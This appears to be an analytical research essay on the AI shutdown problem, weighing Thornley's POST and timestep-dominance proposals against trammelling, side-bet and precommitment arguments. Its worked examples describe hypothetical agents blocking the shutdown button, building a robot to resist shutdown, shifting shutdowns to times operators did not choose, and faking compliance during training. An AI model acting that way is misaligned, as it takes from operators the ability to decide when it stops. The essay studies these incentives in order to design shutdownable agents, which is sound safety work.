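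Petersen is right about which runs the agent may end up with, and the commenter is right about the first step, but they disagree about what this means for shutdown. The commenter had hoped that an agent with gaps would only seek better outcomes within its current class, and would never act to move itself to another class or to stop other people from moving it. The agent in this example moves itself to noon because it can gain by coming back. If it refused, it would pass up a guaranteed gain, and the commenter suspects that a capable agent would notice this and modify itself to stop refusing.

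The example is more or less worrying depending on who arranges the trades. If an operator offers both, the agent only accepts a noon deadline and then an extension. The commenter imagines a more troubling case, in which an agent arranges to go inactive to avoid detection and reactivate itself when conditions are better. The trades alone don't show that an agent would do this. Petersen objects that examples taken from the shutdown problem leave out Thornley's other requirements, and the commenter admits to not fully understanding Petersen's rule. Still, the example shows that an agent can have a reason to change its shutdown time even if it has no preference between the times.

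### Three questions to ask about an agent

The question of whether an agent's gaps have closed therefore has to be split into three more specific questions, which can have different answers for the same agent.

1. **Is more than one length permissible?** Petersen's results are about this question. A developer can look for evidence by repeating an offer in fresh episodes and by making one of the runs better or worse. If the agent still sometimes takes each length, the gap is probably open. If it always takes the same one, it may have a preference or only a fixed habit.

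2. **Does the agent pay to change length?** This is Wentworth's test, and it needs offers in both directions, with differences in value large enough that the cost alone can't explain a refusal. The developer also has to know what each payment leads to. The agent in the commenter's example pays for a noon schedule although it has no preference for noon over midnight, while an agent with a fixed habit of choosing longer runs might never pay for one.

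3. **Does the agent defend a length once it has chosen it?** To find out, an operator has to try to change the shutdown time after the agent has settled on a plan. An office agent might pay for a later slot in a job queue and still give way when its operator moves the shutdown forward. Another agent might draw its length at random at the start and then resist every change. Repeated runs of this agent would show no bias towards longer lives, but its operators would have lost the ability to decide when it shuts down.

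## Timestep dominance and the choices it takes away

Thornley uses a second principle, timestep dominance, to give an agent with preference gaps a reason to leave its shutdown button alone. Tampering with the button uses up resources, so he wants the agent to compare its options separately for each possible shutdown time and never spend resources just to make one time more likely than another.

### Comparing options one shutdown time at a time

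Thornley divides time into timesteps and assumes that a number, called a utility, can represent how well the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. He can then write a trajectory as a list. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent gets a utility of 6 at timestep 1 and a utility of 2 at timestep 2, then shuts down when someone presses the button at timestep 3. The trajectory's total utility is 8. A lottery's expected total utility is the average of the totals it might yield, weighted by their probabilities.

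In his main example, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone or block it. Blocking it lowers the agent's utility at timestep 1 by 1 unit but makes it much more likely that shutdown happens later.

| Action | Shutdown at timestep 2 | Shutdown at timestep 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | ⟨1, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9 | ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1 |
| Block | ⟨0, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1 | ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9 |

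Leave has an expected total utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and Block has 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximises expected total utility will block the button. But Leave yields more than Block at either shutdown time, with 1 rather than 0 if shutdown happens at timestep 2 and 3 rather than 2 if it happens at timestep 3. Block has the higher expected total only because it makes the longer trajectory more likely.

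The general definition uses sublotteries, which keep some of the trajectories in a lottery and scale up their probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose a lottery yields ⟨4, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2, ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.6 and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2. The sublottery for shutdown at timestep 2 keeps only ⟨4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, shutdown⟩, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. Its expected total utility is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.

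Write EU(X | *t*) for the expected total utility of the sublottery that X yields given shutdown at time *t*. Lottery X timestep-dominates lottery Y if and only if:

1. EU(X | *t*) ≥ EU(Y | *t*) for every possible shutdown time *t*, and
2. EU(X | *t*) > EU(Y | *t*) for at least one of them.

An agent satisfies the timestep dominance principle if it prefers lottery X to lottery Y whenever X timestep-dominates Y. Thornley calls such agents TD-agents. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth imagines the agent as a committee with one member for each shutdown time, where each member cares only about runs that end at its own time. One lottery timestep-dominates another if switching to it makes some member better off and no member worse off.

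In a footnote, Thornley adds the condition that X and Y must give positive probability to the same shutdown times. Without it, the definition would sometimes depend on what an option yields given an event that the option makes impossible. Suppose the agent is certain that blocking will work, so Block yields ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 1 (own working). Block can't lead to shutdown at timestep 2, but Leave can, so Leave no longer timestep-dominates Block. An agent that fell back on expected total utility would then block the button, because 2 is more than 1.2. If the agent thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the block will fail, and still loses 1 unit by trying, the principle applies again.

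Thornley answers that the condition holds for any agent with *regular* credences, meaning one that gives probability 0 only to contradictions and probability 1 only to logical truths. Such an agent never completely rules out a shutdown at any timestep. Regularity also matters for his argument about trammelling.

In the general version of the definition, X timestep-dominates Y if the agent finds X's sublottery at least as good as Y's given each shutdown time, and prefers it given some shutdown time. The agent doesn't have to compare sublotteries by expected total utility, and could be averse to risk, for example. Thornley welcomes this flexibility because a different way of comparing sublotteries might make it easier to show that resisting shutdown is always timestep-dominated.

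### What a TD-agent gives up

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. You will either be jailed for non-payment or you won't, and in both cases you will wish you had kept the money, so you should keep it. The argument ignores that paying your taxes makes jail less likely. Thorstad is discussing agents trained to do as well as they can given each length without favouring any length, but the comparison applies just as well to a TD-agent choosing between Leave and Block.

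Thornley gives an example in which this has a real drawback. At timestep 1, an agent that wants to make money can either work for $1 or steal $2. It has a 1% chance of being shut down at timestep 2 if it works and a 99% chance if it steals, because its operators will object to the theft. In both cases, if it survives timestep 2, it makes $1 at each later timestep until shutdown at timestep 100.

If shutdown comes at timestep 2, stealing yields $2 and working yields $1. If it comes at timestep 100, stealing yields $100 and working yields $99. Stealing therefore timestep-dominates working, and a TD-agent will steal. By my calculation, the expected amount is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 99 = $98.02 for working and 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = $2.98 for stealing. The agent gives up about $95 in expectation to get a dollar more at each shutdown time.

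Thornley accepts this recklessness because he thinks shutdownability requires it. Suppose the same agent has already annoyed its operators, who will almost certainly shut it down at timestep 2. It can carry on making money and earn $2 now, or it can disable the button, which earns only $1 now but reduces the chance of early shutdown to 1%. People want it to carry on. But carrying on involves the same money and probabilities as stealing, and disabling the button involves the same ones as working. If an agent that considers only money and probabilities chooses to work in the first case, it must also choose to disable the button in the second.

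An agent that objected to tampering itself could tell the two cases apart and make the choice people want in both. But Thornley doubts that developers can train this aversion reliably, so he suggests retraining instead. Because a TD-agent doesn't resist shutdown, its operators can switch it off and teach it to care about not stealing. If stealing then brings 0 at timestep 1 instead of 2, working yields more for either shutdown time, so the agent will work. It will still leave the button alone in the other case, which doesn't involve stealing.

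This reply is reasonable if the first theft does limited damage, but less reassuring if one reckless act can do great harm before anyone presses the button. Timestep dominance alone does not prevent such an act if the agent gains even slightly from it given each possible shutdown time.

### Why resisting is supposed to lose

Thornley's conclusion that TD-agents never resist shutdown depends on a claim about the world as well as a principle about preferences. The claim, which he calls "Not Resisting Always Timestep-Dominates Resisting", is that for every way an agent could try to stop people from pressing the button, some available way of not resisting timestep-dominates it.

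He argues that resisting shutdown uses at least a little time, energy or computing power, which the agent could use to pursue its goals instead. Doing so would make it better off given shutdown at some time and no worse off given shutdown at any other. The agent doesn't have to gain at every shutdown time. For example, if the computing power saved is useful only in the evening, the agent gains nothing given a noon shutdown but does better given a midnight shutdown, so not resisting still timestep-dominates resisting.

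A TD-agent would then prefer some form of non-resistance to every form of resistance. Maximality says that an agent may choose an option only if it doesn't prefer any other available option, so the agent never resists. Thornley makes a similar argument about causing shutdown, since pressing the button also uses up resources.

Thornley presents the claim as a hypothesis. It would be false if resisting sometimes had no downside for the agent or even benefited it, a possibility that needs separate treatment. In his argument about trammelling, he assumes the hypothesis and asks whether repeated choice could still lead a TD-agent to resist.

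### The argument that trammelling can't reach the button

Thornley sets out this argument in a comment addressed to Wentworth, written before he published *The Shutdown Problem*. It has two parts.

Trammelling can fill a preference gap by turning a lack of preference into a preference, but it can't remove or reverse a preference that the agent already has. So if timestep dominance already makes the agent prefer Leave to Block, trammelling can't change that.

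The second part addresses the suspicion that trammelling could work indirectly. Under POST, the agent starts with a preference gap between ⟨1, shutdown⟩, the likely result of Leave, and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, the likely result of Block. If the agent came to prefer ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, it might seem to have a reason to choose Block.

It would have one if it treated the closed gap as an ordinary preference and maximised expected utility. Let *g* be the amount by which the agent now values ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ above ⟨1, shutdown⟩, and leave its comparisons between trajectories of the same length unchanged (own working). If ⟨0, shutdown⟩ is worth 0 and ⟨1, shutdown⟩ is worth 1, then ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ is worth 1 + *g* and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ is worth 2 + *g*. Leave is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + *g*) = 1.1 + 0.1*g*, and Block is worth 0.9 × (1 + *g*) = 0.9 + 0.9*g*. The agent prefers Block if *g* is greater than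 0.25. If *g* is smaller, it prefers Leave in this example, but it would prefer Block if blocking sacrificed little enough utility. So an agent that has any preference for the longer trajectory and maximises expected utility will violate timestep dominance in some cases.

Thornley replies that the gap will close only if the agent faces a choice between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, and that a competent agent won't face this choice and then one between Leave and Block. In the first choice, neither option can lead to ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, so the agent must give that trajectory probability 0, but when it later considers Leave, it must give the same trajectory a positive probability.

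This change would violate two standard requirements on belief. According to Conditionalisation, an agent that learns something should discard the possibilities it has ruled out and scale up the probabilities of the rest, so a possibility with probability 0 stays at 0. According to Regularity, only contradictions should get probability 0, so the agent shouldn't have given ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ probability 0 to begin with. Thornley thinks the point generalises. Trammelling can make an agent choose a timestep-dominated lottery only if it creates a preference between parts of the two lotteries, and the agent must have faced those parts before it faced the whole lotteries.

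He adds in a footnote that an agent may reliably choose one option over another to avoid a loss without being willing to spend resources to get that option. If trammelling produces only this "as if" preference, the agent still won't give up 1 unit of utility to choose Block.

Thornley describes the argument as new thinking and says he isn't yet confident that he has got things figured out.

### Whether existing preferences survive

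The claim that trammelling only fills gaps fits well with Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent first discards any plan that another available plan beats, then uses its earlier comparisons only to choose among the rest. If the agent prefers Leave to Block, it discards Block in the first step, so nothing it turned down earlier can lead it to choose Block.

This matters when operators try to move a shutdown from midnight to noon. Petersen's rule alone makes the agent resist to get a run worth 19 that ends at midnight, rather than accept one worth 4 that ends at noon. Timestep dominance doesn't help when both outcomes are certain, because the two options then have no shutdown time in common.

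Suppose instead that the agent gives some probability to each time (own working). If it gives way, shutdown comes at noon with probability 0.99, for a utility of 4, and at midnight with probability 0.01, for a utility of 20. If it resists, shutdown comes at noon with probability 0.01 and at midnight with probability 0.99, and the effort lowers its utility by 1, to 3 or 19. Resisting has a much higher expected utility, 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 19 = 18.84 against 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 20 = 4.16. But giving way is better conditional on either shutdown time, so a TD-agent rejects resisting and gives way.

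Timestep dominance therefore removes a kind of resistance that Petersen's rule would otherwise require. This is probably the best evidence that the two principles work well together.

Resolute agents, the kind Thornley has in mind, may be an exception because they stick to their original plan whatever they later prefer. Sticking to the plan is harmless when the agent knows what every choice leads to, because a plan that ends in a dominated option is itself dominated and the agent won't adopt it. When chance is involved, an agent may gain by committing beforehand to a step it will later disprefer, as can happen with side bets.

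The "as if" remark is a weaker defence because it is in tension with Thornley's hypothesis that reliable choice and willingness to pay go together in artificial agents. If the hypothesis is true, an agent that comes to choose longer runs reliably should also become willing to pay for them. Thornley can consistently treat trammelling as an exception, but he would need evidence that the two dispositions separate in that case and not in others that matter.

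### Probabilities that start at zero

Thornley's point about belief is sound for an agent that foresees every possibility from the start. Taken strictly, it implies that such an agent never chooses between two bare trajectories. The agent always gives some probability to shutdown at a different time, so all its real choices are between lotteries.

Trammelling can still happen between these lotteries (own working). Suppose three schedules each give some probability to both noon and midnight. The agent starts with a noon schedule worth 5 given noon and 19 given midnight, and swaps it for a midnight schedule worth 3 given noon and 20 given midnight. Someone then offers it a second noon schedule, worth 4 given noon and 18 given midnight. The agent refuses because the schedule it gave up was better given either time, although neither remaining schedule timestep-dominates the other. This closes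 a preference gap without raising any probability from zero.

Since neither schedule timestep-dominates the other, refusing the offer doesn't violate timestep dominance. The example therefore supports Thornley's conclusion but casts doubt on his argument for it, because regular credences don't stop preference gaps from closing. A TD-agent avoids Block because it already prefers Leave, regardless of which gaps have closed elsewhere.

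Thornley's assumption that a gap closes only when the agent faces a choice between the two options is also too strong if closed gaps behave like ordinary preferences, because closing one gap can then close others. Suppose an agent now favours a long run worth 1 over a short run worth 2, having earlier turned down a short run worth 3 (own working). It also prefers a long run worth 2 to a long run worth 1, and a short run worth 2 to a short run worth 1. By transitivity, it favours the long run worth 2 over the short run worth 1. These are the totals of ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, shutdown⟩, so that gap has closed even though the agent never chose between the two.

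The biggest difficulty arises when an agent discovers a possibility it hadn't thought of. A capable agent will sometimes find a new tool, or learn that a process it thought was finished can continue. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen treats such a discovery differently from the outcome of a chance event. An agent that foresees a chance event has a probability for each result and a plan for what to do afterwards, but it has neither for a possibility it is unaware of. When it discovers that possibility, it faces another choice at what it had thought was the end of its decision problem.

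Suppose at nine o'clock the agent thinks its only options are a noon run worth 5 and a midnight run worth 20, and it picks the midnight run (own working). At eleven it discovers that it could switch to a noon run worth 4. If the agent had foreseen this option, Petersen would say that refusing it was part of the plan the agent had freely chosen. But the agent didn't foresee it, so it had no such plan. It must still refuse the switch if it is never to take something worse than it knows it could have had. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

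This kind of learning doesn't exactly violate Conditionalisation, which tells an agent how to revise the probabilities it has. An agent that has never considered a possibility may have no probability for it to revise. But the effect is similar, because a possibility that played no part in the agent's earlier choice now has a positive probability. An agent could choose between what it takes to be two fixed schedules and only later learn that it can influence the chance of each. Thornley thinks competent agents will avoid this order of events.

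Thornley suggests that developers might be able to train agents not to update in the way his argument rules out. That may be possible for an agent that wrongly assigns probability 0 to a possibility it has considered. It is a much less attractive remedy for unawareness, because an agent that always ignored newly discovered options would be bad at most difficult tasks.

There is also a tension with Thornley's plan to train POST partly in environments where the agent knows for certain which trajectory each action leads to, and to train timestep dominance with choices between lotteries. A learning agent could therefore face ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ as certain outcomes in one episode and as possible outcomes of Leave and Block in another. This involves no irrational change of belief, because the episodes are separate situations. Even if developers erase the agent's memory between episodes,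 training changes its dispositions from one episode to the next. Whether those changes fill preference gaps depends on the rewards, not on Conditionalisation or Regularity.

So for agents that learn and discover, the point about belief gives the argument little support, and Thornley has to rely on the agent already preferring not to resist. It therefore matters where this preference comes from.

### Where the preference for not resisting comes from

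The preference might come from POST. According to Thornley, Petersen has proved that the general version of timestep dominance follows from POST and a principle called Comparability Class Dominance. The principle is roughly that an agent prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y given each comparability class, and prefers X to Y given at least one class.

Under POST, each length is its own comparability class, so comparing Leave and Block given each class is the same as comparing them given each shutdown time. Leave is better given shutdown at timestep 2 and given shutdown at timestep 3, so the agent must prefer Leave.

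Now suppose the agent comes to prefer ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩ (own working). It can already compare ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ with ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, and ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with ⟨0, shutdown⟩. If comparability is transitive, all four trajectories belong to one class. Comparability Class Dominance then reduces to "the agent prefers Leave to Block if it prefers Leave to Block", which is true but useless. Closing one preference gap has therefore removed the protection that the derivation gave for both lengths.

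With more than two lengths, part of the derivation still holds, but it may no longer rule out resisting shutdown. Suppose noon and midnight have merged into one class, while runs in which nobody ever presses the button still form their own (own working). Resisting a noon shutdown makes a midnight shutdown much more likely and costs the agent 1 unit of utility in every case. The agent may now prefer to resist given that shutdown happens at noon or midnight, but resisting leaves it 1 unit worse off given that nobody ever presses the button. Neither option is at least as good as the other in both classes, so Comparability Class Dominance no longer requires the agent to leave the button alone.

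Whether trammelling removes the premise depends on what a preference is. If an agent that refuses a worse noon run is only following its plan, as Petersen holds, it still satisfies POST and the derivation still works. On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent that has come to reliably choose certain long runs over certain short ones no longer satisfies POST. This definition makes POST easy to test, but it also means that the derivation fails whenever this kind of trammelling occurs.

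Developers could train timestep dominance directly instead of relying on the derivation. Thornley proposes giving the agent pop-up questions, such as whether to spend ten seconds making early shutdown less likely, or some computation making it more likely. In the training environment, these resources would always have been useful elsewhere, so "yes" is always the dominated answer, and the agent gets a lower reward for choosing it. Developers then check the agent's answers to new questions. An agent trained this way might keep refusing dominated options even after some of its preference gaps had closed.

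POST would still matter, but for a different reason. Thornley worries that an agent that already prefers longer runs could pretend to accept timestep dominance during training so that it can resist shutdown later. An agent that doesn't prefer any longer run to a shorter one would gain nothing by pretending. He therefore wants to train POST from the start of reinforcement learning, when the agent probably can't yet plan this kind of deception.

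Preference gaps that closed after training would close too late to motivate this deception. But the agent would then have a new reason to make sacrifices for a longer run, along with a trained habit of refusing to. That habit resembles the trained aversion to button-tampering that Thornley considers too unreliable. Timestep dominance is easier to reward accurately than such an aversion and, he argues, simple enough that the agent is unlikely to learn something else by mistake. But these advantages do more to help the agent learn the principle than to keep the agent following it once it has a motive not to.

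### How the argument has changed

In the updated version of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley treats his two-part argument as unsettled. He asks how much of a problem trammelling is likely to be and refers readers to Petersen's work and his own earlier comment. He also suggests a different defence, that timestep dominance might protect the gaps. Filling a gap would use up some of the agent's resources. The only gaps to fill are between trajectories of different lengths, and he argues that filling these wouldn't help the agent choose better given any particular shutdown time. If so, leaving the gaps open timestep-dominates filling them.

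This works for an agent that already plans around its gaps, but not for one that doesn't. Suppose an agent starts with a noon run worth 5, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap it for a midnight run worth 20, and then tosses again to decide whether to swap that for a noon run worth 4 (own working). It ends with the noon run worth 5 half the time and with each of the others a quarter of the time. Given a noon shutdown, its expected utility is (0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4) ÷ 0.75, or about 4.67. If it filled the gap by coming to prefer the midnight run to the noon run worth 4, it would get 5 given noon. If filling the gap also lowers utility by 0.1, the agent's expected utility rises from 4.67 to 4.9 given noon and falls from 20 to 19.9 given midnight. Neither choice timestep-dominates the other, so a TD-agent is free to fill the gap.

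Trammelling may also happen without a separate decision to fill a preference gap. An agent that refuses offers worse than those it has turned down is only choosing among offers, and it can refuse them without giving anything up. The new defence is therefore more useful against agents that would deliberately rewrite their preferences than against the gradual process Wentworth and Petersen were discussing.

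Later versions of the proposal rely on POST more openly. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST and some other conditions imply Neutrality+, a rule under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, which he co-wrote, gives a similar reason for training agents to satisfy POST. Together with conditions that advanced agents will probably meet, POST implies that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. These proofs mean that developers don't have to train every desirable choice between lotteries separately, but they apply only to an agent that still satisfies POST. Developers who rely on them need evidence that the agent still lacks preferences between trajectories of different lengths after long use, when it has faced many more offers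 and discovered options that nobody included in its training.

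## Side bets, precommitment and self-modification

An agent harmed by its preference gaps might bind itself in advance to certain choices or rewrite its own preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps will tend to do this, because it leaves them better off by their original preferences. Four years earlier, Wentworth had claimed that gaps needn't harm an agent.

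### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent with preference gaps as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences. Any subagent can veto a trade, so the committee accepts one only if every subagent prefers the new option.

In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least, but they disagree about the toppings in between, to which they give these utilities:

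| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

A few times, someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with one that has a random topping. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. But if they have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, John vetoes it, and if they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could agree beforehand to drop these two vetoes, so that they sometimes trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

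This agreement can leave one of them worse off if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get a single offer (own working). If they have mushroom, the offer is anchovy with probability 0.2. If they have anchovy, the offer is pepperoni with probability 0.8. Otherwise the offer is cheese, which they refuse. If they keep both vetoes, they are equally likely to end with mushroom or anchovy, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If they drop both vetoes, they end with mushroom with probability 0.4, anchovy with probability 0.2 and pepperoni with probability 0.4. That is worth 2.2 to John but only 1.8 to David, so David won't sign.

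Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John drops his veto for certain, and the two draw lots when they sign, so that David drops his with probability 1/4. The chance of pepperoni is now 0.5 × 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.1, anchovy is back at 0.5, and mushroom is at 0.4. Overall, the contract moves 0.1 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni. John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 1.6 and David's from 2 to 2.1.

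The method works for any agent that prefers B to A and has a preference gap between C and each of them, as long as the relevant offers have some chance of coming up. The agent adopts a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common, so the agent can choose them to keep the frequency of C unchanged while making B more common and A less common. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an agent has an incentive to repeat this until no such trio is left, at which point a utility function can represent its preferences. For a POST-agent, any midnight run and any two noon runs of different value form such a trio.

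The argument is a sketch, meant for others to make rigorous. It assumes, for example, that the subagents agree about how likely each offer is. Subagents with different beliefs might find no contract that suits them all, though they could also bet against each other.

### What foresight changes

John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but judge each later offer on its own. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument depends on this "myopic veto rule" and proposes another, which he calls the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows it won't make a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. If such an agent has mushroom and can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it accepts the anchovy without a contract. Petersen's Dynamic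 Strong Maximality is a more formal rule with much the same effect.

Thornley adds that a short-sighted agent has no reason to change its preferences either, because it never finds out what it missed. He compares the agent to a person who doesn't know that a lottery ticket they didn't buy would have won.

A short-sighted agent could still have a far-sighted designer, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that this designer might be evolution or a training process. Thornley accepts that such a designer might do well to give the agent complete preferences, but only if it expects some money pumps more than others. Suppose the agent loses out by picking A in one pump and by picking B in another. If the two pumps are equally likely and the agent picks A with probability *p*, its chance of losing out is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. If the first pump instead has a probability of 0.6,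 the designer can cut that chance to 0.4 by making the agent always pick B. To lower it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and then the agent can keep its preference gaps. Developers can also choose to design for gaps, although Thornley says he is still working out whether ordinary training methods would interfere.

Wentworth answers that foresight isn't enough, because even a far-sighted agent rarely knows which offers it will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they can't tell whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley replies that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, which the agent would accept with probability *p*, then taking the anchovy amounts to a lottery that yields pepperoni with probability 0.5*p*. The agent can compare this lottery with keeping the mushroom.

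The reply explains how an agent with gaps can avoid throwing anything away, but the agent still behaves much like the committee that signs a contract. Thornley says that the Caprice Rule "already does the shift" from mushroom to pepperoni. Similarly, when Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that would improve on his rule, a commenter suggested that there might be none because an agent following the rule already does what the subagents would have agreed to do. This behavior is harmless when the agent is choosing between pizzas, but over trajectory lengths it can mean moving shutdown from one set of circumstances to another.

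### The same number of shutdowns on different days

In a discussion with Thornley, another commenter described the problem for shutdown using two lotteries. A+ and A− are trajectories of the same length, B is a trajectory of a different length, and the agent prefers A+ to A−. The agent starts with a 10% chance of A+, a 40% chance of A− and a 50% chance of B. It then makes a side bet, which changes these to a 40% chance of A+, a 10% chance of A− and a 50% chance of B. The agent gains, and the chance of each length stays the same.

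The commenter gave only the percentages, so the example and calculations here are my own. Suppose an agent makes money by trading, and at nine each morning it learns whether the evening market will be rich or poor, which are equally likely. A run to midnight is worth 10 on a rich day and 2 on a poor one, and a run to noon is worth 1 on either. The operators are uneasy about what the agent does in rich markets, so they stop it at noon on 80% of rich days but only 20% of poor days. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets the midnight run worth 10 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the midnight run worth 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a noon run otherwise.

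The agent could instead arrange to block three-quarters of the noon shutdowns on rich days and to cause a noon shutdown on three-quarters of the poor days when the operators would have let it run. It could also do only one of these.

| Plan | Midnight run worth 10 | Midnight run worth 2 | Noon run worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Resist on rich days | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
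| Cause shutdown on poor days | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Do both | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Doing both is the commenter's side bet. Half the runs still end at noon, so anyone who only counted shutdowns wouldn't notice a change. But on 60% of days the run now ends at a time the operators didn't choose. On rich days, when the operators most want the agent to stop at noon, it does so on 20% of them instead of 80%.

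One participant in the discussion asked why this matters if the overall chance of shutdown stays the same. The reply was that people want the button so they can decide when to use it. An agent that prevents some shutdowns they want and causes others they don't want makes two kinds of mistake, which don't cancel out. If an operator presses the button because the agent is doing damage, an extra shutdown at a time when it is doing none doesn't help.

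The example also shows how much of the committee argument still holds after Thornley's reply. Suppose the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button, and fill its preference gap by adding a fixed amount *g* to the value of every midnight run (own working). If *g* is above −1, the best plan is to resist on rich days and do nothing on poor ones. If *g* is below −9, the best plan is to cause shutdown on poor days and do nothing on rich ones. Between those values, it is best to do both. Leaving the button alone is never best, because doing both beats it by 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4 whatever *g* is. So subagents who disagree completely about whether midnight is better than noon would still agree to make the side bet. Likewise, the bet ranks above leaving the button alone in every completion that Petersen uses to represent such an agent, though the completions differ on when the run should end.

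### How timestep dominance handles the bet

Timestep dominance compares the plans separately for each shutdown time. Given a midnight shutdown, the agent's expected utility is (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 3.6 if it leaves the button alone and (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 8.4 if it makes the side bet. Given a noon shutdown, its expected utility is 1 either way. The side bet is therefore better for a midnight shutdown and no worse for a noon one, so if the bet is free, a TD-agent must make it (own working).

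Now suppose that setting up the bet lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 however long it runs. Its expected utility is then 8.3 given midnight and 0.9 given noon, compared with 3.6 and 1 if it leaves the button alone. Neither lottery timestep-dominates the other, so a second rule has to settle the choice. If that rule gives any weight to the size of gains and losses, a gain of 4.7 at midnight will seem worth a loss of 0.1 at noon. Timestep dominance would rule the bet out only if the loss were at least 4.8. The loss of 0.1 stops timestep dominance from requiring the bet only because it also lowers utility in noon runs. If the loss came entirely from the agent's evening work, the figures would be 8.3 and 1, and timestep dominance would require the bet again.

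The commenter who proposed the lotteries took Thornley to be relying on losses like these. If every attempt to influence the button makes B slightly worse, the bet is no longer a clear improvement. The commenter objected that this only permits the agent to refuse the bet, whereas a safeguard should forbid the agent from taking it.

Once the agent has heard the morning's news, Thornley's claim that not resisting always timestep-dominates resisting rules out the bet. If the day is rich and resisting lowers the value of each outcome by 0.1, leaving the button alone gives the agent 1 if it stops at noon and 10 if it stops at midnight, while resisting gives it 0.9 or 9.9. On a poor day, leaving the button alone gives it 1 or 2, and causing a shutdown gives it 0.9 or 1.9. So whatever the news, a TD-agent will leave the button alone from nine o'clock onwards. It will want to make the side bet, despite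 the loss of 0.1, only before nine, when a midnight run might turn out to be worth either 10 or 2 and the agent can still change the odds between them. To gain from the bet, it must commit itself before the news to doing something that it won't want to do afterwards.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues noticed in 2015 that some proposed solutions to the shutdown problem give agents an incentive of this kind, called "managing the news". Thornley accepts that his own proposal also creates this incentive, and adapts one of their cases to show it.

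An agent makes $1 at each of the first two timesteps and will see the result of a coin toss at the first. If the coin lands heads, the agent will make nothing at timestep 3 and shut down at timestep 4. If it lands tails, there is an 80% chance that the agent will shut down at timestep 3. Otherwise it will make $3 at timestep 3 and shut down at timestep 4. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails, cutting the chance of shutdown at timestep 3 from 80% to 20%. (Thornley's text says that the robot acts on heads, but his probabilities fit tails.)

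Given shutdown at timestep 3, the agent makes $2 with or without the robot. Given shutdown at timestep 4, it expects (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ 0.6 = $2.50 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) ÷ 0.9 = $3.33 with it. If the robot is free, the agent will build it, because the later shutdown then goes along with good news more often. The robot also raises the overall chance of the later shutdown from 60% to 90%, but that doesn't matter to the agent. Building the robot is like the plan of resisting only on rich days. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent commits itself to seeking shutdown if the news is bad, which is like the plan of causing shutdown only on poor days.

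Thornley points out that an agent can manage the news even if it judges its actions purely by their effects. It only has to assess its prospects separately for each trajectory length, because the robot really does change which circumstances go with a late shutdown. The name "managing the news" is therefore misleading, since it suggests an agent that confuses evidence with causes, like someone who avoids the doctor so as not to be ill.

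Thornley doesn't expect this to cause much trouble in practice, partly because the agent needs some way to bind itself, or it will simply leave the button alone when the time comes. Binding takes resources, and if it costs anything at every length, timestep dominance no longer requires it. In his version with a cost, the robot takes $1 out of the first timestep. The agent then expects $1 instead of $2 given the earlier shutdown, and $2.33 instead of $2.50 given the later one, so building the robot is worse at both times (own working). This result depends on the $1 cost exceeding the robot's benefit at the later time, which is only about 83 cents. If the robot cost ten cents, the agent would expect $1.90 and $3.23, and timestep dominance would neither require nor rule out building it. Thornley's advice that developers should make commitments expensive is sensible, but how expensive they need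 to be depends on how much the agent stands to gain.

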